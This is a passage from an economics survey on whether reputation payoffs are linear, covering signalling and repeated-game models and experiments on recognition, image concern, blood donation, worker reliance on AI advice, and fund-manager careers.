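A linear payoff never produces this kind of conformity when actions have no upper limit. If people simply wanted observers to infer a high v, they would all raise their actions by the same amount, and observers could still infer their tastes, no matter how much people cared about their image. Orzach draws the same contrast with Holmström's model.

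Conformity can also stop a community from learning what its members think. Suppose nobody knows the average taste m, and people act one after another, each seeing what the others did. Someone who likes drinking will take her own taste as a sign that others like it too, so she feels less need to hide it. If m has a variance of 1, individual tastes vary around m with a variance of 1, and κ is 0.32, the first person acts as if κ were only 0.16. As people learn more about m, they rely less on their own taste to guess it, and the effective κ rises to 0.21 for the second person, 0.24 for the third and 0.256 for the fourth. The fourth therefore hides her taste completely, as does everyone after her, and the community learns nothing more about m than the first three people revealed.

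Orzach uses the full model to explain why correcting people's beliefs about others can work better than giving them facts. He cites a study by Schroeder and Prentice, in which students who learned their classmates' real views on alcohol drank about 40% less than students who heard only about the health risks. This shows that beliefs about other people matter, but not that the image payoff peaks at the average. Learning that more classmates disapproved of alcohol than they had thought might also lead students to drink less if their payoff fell the more they seemed to like alcohol.

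An official may want to look unbiased for similar reasons. In an application in *Signaling with Private Monitoring* (Cisternas and Kolb, 2020), a politician facing re-election loses the square of the distance between the public's estimate of her bias and its initial estimate. Her loss depends only on the posterior mean, whereas Orzach's payoff also falls with observers' uncertainty. Suppose bias has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 among politicians. With Orzach's payoff and a κ of 1, the average image loss is 1 whatever the public learns. With the politician's payoff, the average loss is 0 if the public learns nothing, 0.5 if it learns enough to halve the variance of its beliefs, and 1 if it learns everything. She therefore has a much stronger interest in keeping the public uninformed.

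Cisternas and Kolb find that a politician can benefit from not knowing her own reputation. If she can't see what the public thinks of her, she has to guess it from her past actions. A strongly biased politician will assume that those actions have revealed her bias, so she tries harder to appear neutral. This makes politicians with different biases behave more alike, and the public learns less from each action. That benefit can outweigh the drawback of not knowing how much she needs to correct her reputation.

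People differ in the reputation they want. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024) considers people who share news to show where they stand politically. Their payoff falls as the distance between their true worldview and the receiver's estimate of it grows, so a strong partisan gains by sharing a story that marks her as one, while a moderate loses by sharing it. The model also includes people who want to seem able, whose payoff is the probability that the receiver thinks they are able.

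### More than one trait

A person with several traits can still have a linear reputation payoff. If a worker's output is three times her coding skill plus twice her sales skill, employers will pay three times her expected coding skill plus twice her expected sales skill. This sum is the expected value of a single index, so one number is enough to summarize her reputation. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, reputations for generosity and greed combine the same way because both have constant weights.

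An index no longer works if employers use what they learn to match people to jobs, as in Holmström's example of the routine and demanding jobs. Suppose a coder produces 10 times her coding skill and a salesperson 10 times her sales skill. A generalist with a skill of 0.5 in each area earns 5. A specialist has a skill of 1 in one area and 0 in the other. She also earns 5 if employers can't tell which area she is skilled in, but 10 after a test that tells them. An index that adds up her skills equals 1 both before and after the test, even though the test doubles her pay. Her pay is 10 times the larger of the two posterior means.

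Sometimes even the full list of posterior means isn't enough. Suppose a job needs two skills, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and output is 10 times their product. If the skills are independent, expected output is 2.5. If they always go together it is 5, and if nobody has both it is 0. The posterior means are 0.5 and 0.5 in all three cases, so employers need to know how likely each combination of skills is.

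The model of AI agents in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* can handle such cases because it keeps the whole posterior distribution over an agent's traits. Clients form this posterior from the agent's history, which may include past output, reviews, benchmark scores and certificates, and use it to predict how well the agent would do a particular job.

The model also lets an agent do many jobs at once by running copies of itself, limited mainly by the cost of computing. If copies of the specialist in the example could take both the coding job and the sales job, they would earn 10 in total with or without the test, and an index would work again. But clients in the model hire an agent only if they expect a profit. If each client needed an expected output of at least 6, nobody would hire the specialist before the test and one client would hire her afterwards, so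 the test would again be valuable.

### When the value depends on how others will play

Economists also use the word "reputation" in the theory of repeated games, where a player's past actions affect how others treat him later. There, they derive the value of a reputation within the model.

The standard example is a chain store that faces a different potential competitor in each of several towns. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), the store earns *a* if the competitor stays out, 0 if it lets the competitor in and −1 if it starts a price war. The competitor gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if the store lets it in and *b* − 1 if the store starts a price war. Let *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5.

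Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows these payoffs, the store gains nothing by fighting early competitors to scare off later ones. In the last town, the store has nobody left to scare, so it won't fight and the competitor enters. Fighting in the second-last town can't affect what happens in the last, so the store won't fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

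Kreps and Wilson add a small chance p that the store is tough, meaning it prefers to fight. An ordinary store then has a reason to imitate a tough one, because a single peaceful response would prove it isn't tough. In their equilibrium, a competitor stays out if p is above bⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. With b at 0.5, the cutoff is 1/2 in the last town, 1/4 in the one before, then 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If there are ten towns and p is 0.1, the first seven competitors stay out.

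The value of p to an ordinary store therefore rises in steps. With ten towns, it is 14 if p is between 1/16 and 1/8, 16 if p is between 1/8 and 1/4, 18 if p is between 1/4 and 1/2, and 20 if p is above 1/2. Raising p from 0.07 to 0.12 gains the store nothing, while raising it from 0.12 to 0.13 keeps out one more competitor. Each doubling of a small p is worth about the same, so the overall shape is concave. The value of p also depends on how many towns are ahead. With twenty, a p of 0.1 would be worth 34 instead of 14. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise find that a price war can be worth fighting to deter later competitors even if it loses money on its own.

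Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result in 1989 and 1992. A sufficiently patient player can secure nearly the payoff he would get by committing in advance to his best action, as long as others think there is some chance that he is committed to it. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studies the limits of this result using a simple game between a seller and a series of buyers. A buyer trusts the seller if she thinks high quality is more likely than low. If she trusts him, he earns 2 from supplying high quality and 3 from supplying low quality. If she doesn't, he earns −1 from high quality and 0 from low quality.

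Suppose buyers see everything the seller has supplied and think there is one chance in 1,000 that he always supplies high quality. If he keeps supplying it, that probability at least doubles each time a buyer who didn't trust him receives high quality. After nine such sales it is above a half, and every later buyer trusts him. He loses at most 1 on each of those nine sales and earns 2 on every later one. For a very patient seller, a reputation of 0.001 is therefore worth almost as much as one of 0.5, whereas a payoff proportional to reputation would make it worth a five-hundredth as much.

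Pei shows that this can fail if buyers see only the seller's last few sales and what earlier buyers chose. A patient seller will supply high quality even if doing so has only a small chance of winning later buyers' trust, so there are equilibria in which buyers respond very little to quality and learn very slowly, and the seller earns no more than he would without a reputation. Pei suggests that this may help explain persistent mistrust in some markets in developing countries, such as those for malaria drugs. In his model, inspecting a small share of products and certifying the good ones would solve the problem if nobody could forge the certificates, but just warning buyers about the bad ones would not.

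*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) returns to a linear payoff in a model with a long future. A firm's reputation x is the market's belief that its product is good, and the firm can invest to improve the product. In the 2010 working version, a good product is worth 1 to consumers and a bad one 0, so consumers will pay x. The firm's profit at any moment is x minus the cost of its investment. Unlike Kreps and Wilson's chain store, this firm benefits from its reputation even if rivals don't change their behavior. Improvements in quality also last for some time, so investing today raises future revenue even if the market expects the firm to stop investing.

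The firm's incentive still depends on what consumers can observe. If a good product occasionally produces a breakthrough that proves its quality, a breakthrough raises revenue by 0.8 for a firm with a reputation of 0.2 and by 0.1 for a firm with a reputation of 0.9. Firms with poor reputations therefore have the most reason to invest. If a bad product occasionally fails in a way that proves it is bad, a failure lowers revenue by 0.9 for the firm at 0.9 and by 0.2 for the firm at 0.2, so firms with good reputations have the most reason to invest.

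Incentives change again if the firm closes down when its reputation falls far enough. In *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013), the firm stops investing as its reputation approaches that level, because investment pays off only gradually and the firm may not survive long enough to benefit. By contrast, a manager just below a promotion bar works hard because the reward comes as soon as she passes it.

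## What measurements show about the shape of reputation payoffs

Most experiments on image concerns compare people's behavior in public and in private. People usually behave better in public, but a linear payoff, a concave payoff and a promotion threshold can all produce that result. To find the shape of the payoff, researchers have to measure the value of a reputation at several levels. Butera and colleagues did this by asking people what they would pay to let others see how much they had done, or to keep it hidden.

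### Putting a price on recognition

Their first experiment took place at two North Carolina branches of the YMCA, a charity that runs gyms. In 2017 the branches invited their 15,382 members to join a one-month programme in which an anonymous donor gave the YMCA $2 for each day a participant attended. Some participants also entered a recognition scheme. At the end of the month, everyone in the scheme received an email listing each person's name, visits and money raised.

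Before the month began, each participant was given eleven levels of attendance, from no visits to 23 or more. For each level, she said whether she would want to be in the scheme and how much of an $8 reward she would give up to get her wish. Her answers had a 10% chance of counting. If they did, a computer would look up her actual attendance and use her answer for that level. Half the time she would get her wish automatically. Otherwise, the computer would compare her bid with a random price, and she would get her wish and pay that price only if her bid was higher. She therefore had no reason to bid more or less than her wish was worth to her. In the other 90% of cases, a random draw decided who entered the scheme, so observers could infer little from a person's absence from it.

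Pricing each level separately matters because participants overestimated how often they would attend. They expected to come about 12 times without recognition, but those who received none came about 7 times. A single price for joining the scheme would have reflected visits that many people expected to make but never made.

The analysis covers 370 of the 428 people who joined, leaving out the 43 whose answers counted and 15 whose answers bore no clear relation to attendance. Recognition raised attendance by about 1.2 visits, or 17%. At one or more levels, 93% of participants would have paid something to be in the scheme or to stay out of it.

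The other three experiments ran online in April 2020. Participants raised money for the Red Cross by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. After exclusions, there were 968 people from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, 384 from a subject pool at the University of California, Berkeley, and 118 business students from one statistics course at Boston University. Each person did an anonymous round, an anonymous round with pay and a public round. After the public round, a web page could show their photo, score and rank to the rest of their group, and at the two universities it could also show their name. Participants also put a money value on this recognition at each of 18 levels of performance. Public rounds raised 13% more than anonymous ones on Prolific and in Boston, and 14% more at Berkeley.

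The prices seem to measure a real incentive. On Prolific, each 10 points added about 0.93 cents to the price of recognition, and recognition raised the average score by 105 points. If money motivates people as well as esteem does, a payment of 2 cents per 10 points should raise scores by about 226 points, but the actual increase was 186. The same calculation gives 216 points at Berkeley, where the actual increase was 178, and 150 in Boston, where it was 118. Butera and colleagues consider these errors statistically insignificant, but the Prolific error is significant in their full model, where its 95% interval runs from 7 to 125 points.

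### How much the payoff bends

The next table shows the value of recognition at the YMCA, from the curve that Butera and colleagues fitted to answers about attendance close to what each person expected.

| Visits in the month | Value of recognition | Gain from the last five visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$4.40 | |
| 5 | −$0.50 | $3.90 |
| 10 | $2.40 | $2.90 |
| 15 | $4.30 | $1.90 |
| 20 | $5.20 | $0.90 |

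If the payoff were linear in visits, every number in the last column would be the same. The questionnaire grouped high attendance into wide ranges, such as 13 to 17 visits, and people might have treated each range as one equal step, which could explain part of the curvature. But the prices still rose by less and less when Butera and colleagues counted the ranges as equal steps.

The table compares the four samples by how much the slope falls when performance rises by one standard deviation. A value of 0.26 means the slope falls by about 26%, and a straight line has a value of zero. The table also gives the performance level at which recognition changes from a loss to a gain, as a multiple of average performance.

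| Sample | Curvature | 95% interval | Standard | Average payoff from recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMCA | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.38 | 1.85 | about zero |
| Prolific | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.58 | $0.30 |
| Berkeley | 0.14 | −0.09 to 0.36 | 0.87 | $0.42 |
| Boston | −0.07 | −0.41 to 0.28 | 1.61 | −$1.80 |

Butera and colleagues found that the payoff is significantly concave in the YMCA and Prolific samples. The Berkeley and Boston student samples are consistent with both a straight line and as much concavity as in the other two samples, so they are weak evidence for linearity. The Boston sample is too small to rule out substantial concavity or convexity.

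The curvature figures for the three charity samples include a correction from Fries (2023), *Replication Report*. Fries reran the original analysis, reproduced the published results, and found two small coding errors. One concerned the order of the rounds, and correcting it raised the effect of recognition in Boston from 104 to 116 points. Correcting the other raised the Prolific curvature from 0.245 to 0.394. Fries concludes that neither error overturns the findings.

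The second correction does weaken the claim that all four samples might be equally concave. The Prolific estimate now lies above the intervals for both student samples, although the YMCA estimate still lies inside them. A rough calculation that allows for the uncertainty in both estimates suggests that the Prolific estimate's difference from Boston is statistically significant, while its difference from Berkeley falls just short.

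A nearly straight average can also hide curved individual payoffs. Fries fitted a separate curve to each person's answers and found several patterns. Some people valued only very high scores, which he compares to a "winner takes all" preference. Others mainly wanted to avoid very low scores and gained little from going far above the average. If a sample contains both kinds of people, their curves can roughly cancel when averaged. Fries warns that individual answers are noisy. Butera and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes individual differences are normally distributed, and found that curvature varied little between people.

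At the YMCA, 31 of the 370 participants didn't want the highest possible score. The average of their answers peaked at about seven visits, much as one would expect if they wanted to look typical. Recognition had no detectable effect on their attendance.

### Where a loss becomes a gain

If reputation payoffs are linear and everyone puts the same weight on them, the gains and losses from publicity cancel out. The price of recognition should then cross zero at the average, because people revealed to be average are as well off as people about whom observers learn nothing. In these experiments, the price often crossed zero at a different point.

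Butera and colleagues allow for this by writing the payoff as

S(a − ρā),

where a is a person's performance, ā is the average, and S is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The number ρ sets the standard. When it is 1, everyone above the average gains from recognition. When it is higher, some people who do better than average still lose.

In the Boston sample, the price of recognition rose almost linearly, by about $0.35 per 100 points, and reached zero at about 1,490 points. The average score in the public round was only 924, so the average student lost $1.80 despite the nearly linear payoff. On Prolific, the payoff was concave, which by itself would make losses larger than gains. But participants there started to gain at little more than half the average score, so recognition left them better off on average.

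At the YMCA, the average participant roughly broke even in esteem, but participants had been attending about twice as often as the typical member. Butera and colleagues estimate that extending the scheme to every member would cost the average member $3.41 in esteem. This estimate depends much more on the standard than on the curvature. Using the standard from the Prolific sample turns the loss into a gain of $0.70, while using the smaller curvature from Berkeley only reduces the loss to $2.92.

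A high ρ may reflect a dislike of exposure rather than people holding each other to a demanding standard. Someone who dislikes having her name and photo on a web page, whatever her score, would also need a high score before she would pay for recognition. This explanation is plausible because even the best-performing quarter of the Boston students gained nothing on average. The reputation payoff could then be linear and sum to zero, with the dislike of exposure as a separate term. Butera and colleagues instead suggest that shame may be more common among people who know each other, as the Boston students probably did.

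### Visits and traits

In the theory, the payoff is linear in what observers infer about a person's type, whereas participants in these experiments priced a number of visits or points. A payoff can be linear in one of these and curved in the other.

Suppose YMCA members judge each other's dedication by the square root of the number of visits. Perceived dedication then rises by one unit from one visit to four, from four to nine, and from nine to sixteen. If each unit is worth $2, the payoff is linear in perceived dedication, but the dollar value of recognition rises more and more slowly with visits.

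Butera and colleagues estimate one model in which people care about actions and another in which they care about inferred traits. In the second model, the payoff is S(E[θ|a] − ρθ̄), where θ̄ is the average type. They assume a quadratic cost of effort, which makes visits linear in a person's type, so a payoff that is curved in visits is also curved in the trait. Both models give significant concavity in the YMCA and Prolific samples, but in the trait model the result depends on the assumed cost function, because the experiments never measured what observers inferred. Extending the YMCA scheme to everyone lowers the average member's welfare by an estimated $1.18 in the trait model, about a third of the loss in the action model.

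The experiments also can't show whether renaming the type would restore linearity, because they published exact scores. To tell which payoffs renaming can make linear, researchers would also need prices for vaguer information, such as whether a person scored above or below 1,000.

### Do generous people care less about their image?

The zero-sum result also requires that the weight on reputation be unrelated to people's types. Butera and colleagues found support for this. Frequent and infrequent gym-goers valued recognition in much the same way, as did high and low scorers in the anonymous round of the charity task.

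*Measuring image concern* (Henry and Sonntag, 2019) reports a different result from a laboratory game. A player receives 100 tokens and decides how many to put towards a lottery for a stranger. Each token raises the stranger's chance of winning 50 tokens by one percentage point. If the stranger wins nothing, an observer sees the player's photo unless the player has bought anonymity. The observer never learns how much the player gave, so they can't tell an unlucky generous player from a selfish one. The price a player will pay for anonymity therefore measures image concern separately from generosity.

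In Henry and Sonntag's experiment, about a third of players would pay nothing for anonymity and another third would pay large amounts. Those who paid more tended to cooperate less in a later game, especially when nobody was watching. This suggests that less cooperative people care more about their image, which agrees with Friedrichsen and Engelmann's finding about buyers of ordinary chocolate. The conflict with the YMCA and charity results may arise because Henry and Sonntag measured only the wish to avoid a bad impression, while Butera and colleagues also measured the value of good impressions.

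Henry and Sonntag assume that the payoff is linear in observers' expectations. Their game can't test this, because each player puts a price on only one change in reputation. A player who would pay 20 tokens might have a linear payoff with a moderate weight, or a curved payoff that gives the same value for that change.

### Paying blood donors

In 1970, the social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors might reduce the supply of blood. Mellström and Johannesson tested this in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* with 262 students in Gothenburg who had not recently given blood. They invited each student to take the health examination that new donors must pass. One group received no payment, another received 50 Swedish kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

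Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed with payment, and 53% agreed when they could give the money away. Among men, about a third agreed under each offer, with no significant differences. Of the 39 men and women who agreed when they could give the money away, 29 did so.

Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this for people who care about looking generous. They suggest that the women in the experiment cared more about social esteem than the men did. The students filled in their forms privately, but others could see what they had decided because those who declined left the room while those who agreed stayed.

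The evidence for crowding out is only suggestive. For men and women together, the share who agreed fell from 43% to 33% with payment, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare the sexes, and once they controlled for the students' faculties, the fall among women was significant only at the 10% level. A fee might also reduce people's private satisfaction in giving, even if they didn't care what others inferred about them.

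The experiment doesn't test whether reputation payoffs are linear. Each student made a single yes-or-no choice, and nobody measured how generous others thought the donors were. If payment makes donors look less generous, any payoff that rises with perceived generosity, whether linear, concave or convex, will give people less reason to donate.

### Turning down good advice

Reputation can also influence how people work when an employer has clear evidence of their performance. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each choice, workers saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it.

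The job paid $10, and Almog told workers that 30% of them would return for a similar job at $20, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, she also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that her instructions were to judge how accurate they would be if they repeated the AI-assisted task.

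Workers switched on 30.5% of images when the specialist couldn't see it and on 26.2% when she could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and they didn't become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork made no difference.

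The workers' fear of a penalty for relying on the AI was reasonable. When 93 rehired workers acted as evaluators, they gave about one point more for each percentage point of accuracy and 0.36 points less for each percentage point of reliance on the AI. They earned more if the workers they rated highly did well in the next job, so they had a financial reason to care only about accuracy.

Even so, the workers seem to have overreacted. On average, they would have gained about 1.5 points from such evaluators for their lower reliance but lost 2.7 for their lower accuracy. They gave up about 0.6 correct answers for each recommendation they turned down, when doing so was worthwhile only if it meant giving up fewer than 0.36. The comparison is approximate because the evaluators in this exercise were fellow workers rather than the specialist who scored the first job.

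Almog also let the workers choose a strength for their public feedback to mention. When they expected the feedback to reveal their use of AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment rose from 12% to 26%, which indicates that they were worried about seeming to lack it. Effort was still the most popular choice, so a single number for perceived ability might not capture everything they wanted to convey.

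These results show that people will sacrifice performance to make a better impression, but the shape of the reward remains unknown. Almog's rule raised the chance of rehiring in equal steps, from 22% for the lowest tenth of scores to 40% for the highest, but the workers didn't know this. A worker who believed that only the top 30% would be rehired would have been trying to reach a threshold.

### Keeping a job in fund management

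Mutual funds offer better evidence about the shape of career rewards, because anyone can see how a manager's investments performed and whether she kept her job. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, studied 453 managers of American stock funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" if she lost her position and either left fund management or moved to a smaller fund. The termination rate was 15.5% per year.

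For young fund managers, the risk of being fired falls steeply as performance improves from very poor to about the level expected given the market and the fund's risk. Above that point, better performance makes little difference. The chance of keeping the job is therefore a concave function of performance, so a young manager who gambles has more to lose from a bad year than to gain from an equally good one.

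Young managers accordingly take less of the risk specific to their own choice of shares than older managers do, and their portfolios are more conventional. Chevalier and Ellison also found that, for a given level of performance, young managers were more likely to lose their jobs if their portfolios differed greatly from those of similar funds. They therefore have a reason to imitate other managers as well as to avoid risk, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model of experts.

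Performance affects termination more for young managers than for older ones. This fits Holmström's account, in which employers are still learning about young managers' ability. Chevalier and Ellison point out that the reason may instead be that older managers have become harder to remove.

This pattern looks more like a step than a straight line. A company presumably dismisses a manager when its estimate of her ability falls below some threshold. Companies have different thresholds and different information, so the average over many managers is a smooth curve, steep around the typical threshold and flat well above it. If ability and luck are both normally distributed, employers' estimates of ability rise linearly with performance, so the bend in the curve must come from the dismissal decision. With other distributions, some of the bend could come from how employers learn about ability.

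*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* provides further evidence against a purely linear reward. Its model combines managers' pay with the threat of dismissal, and predicts that managers take the most risk after doing much better or much worse than their peers. Data on a large sample of fund managers support this prediction. A risk-neutral manager would have no reason to change her risk in this way if her reward were linear, but she could have one if she had to clear a bar to keep her job, much as with the promotion bar.

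Dismissal is only one way reputation affects a manager's payoff. Promotions were rare in Chevalier and Ellison's sample, at 2.8% per year, because running a large general fund is already near the top of the profession. Where promotions are more common, the reward for excellent performance may be steeper. Investors also tend to move money into funds that have done well and out of those that have done badly, which changes fund companies' income because they usually charge a percentage of the assets they manage. Chevalier and Ellison had no data on managers' contracts, so pay could still rise linearly with perceived ability for those who keep their jobs. Gibbons and Murphy's evidence on chief executives doesn't settle this either, because it concerns how firms adjust bonuses near retirement.

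Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2020), in *Performance Isn't Everything*, found that returns and fund flows largely determine fund managers' careers, but that women are less likely to be promoted and have shorter tenures than men, all else equal. Either employers draw different conclusions about ability from the same results, or they reward something other than ability. In the second case, even a perfect measure of the posterior mean of ability would not be enough to predict a manager's career.
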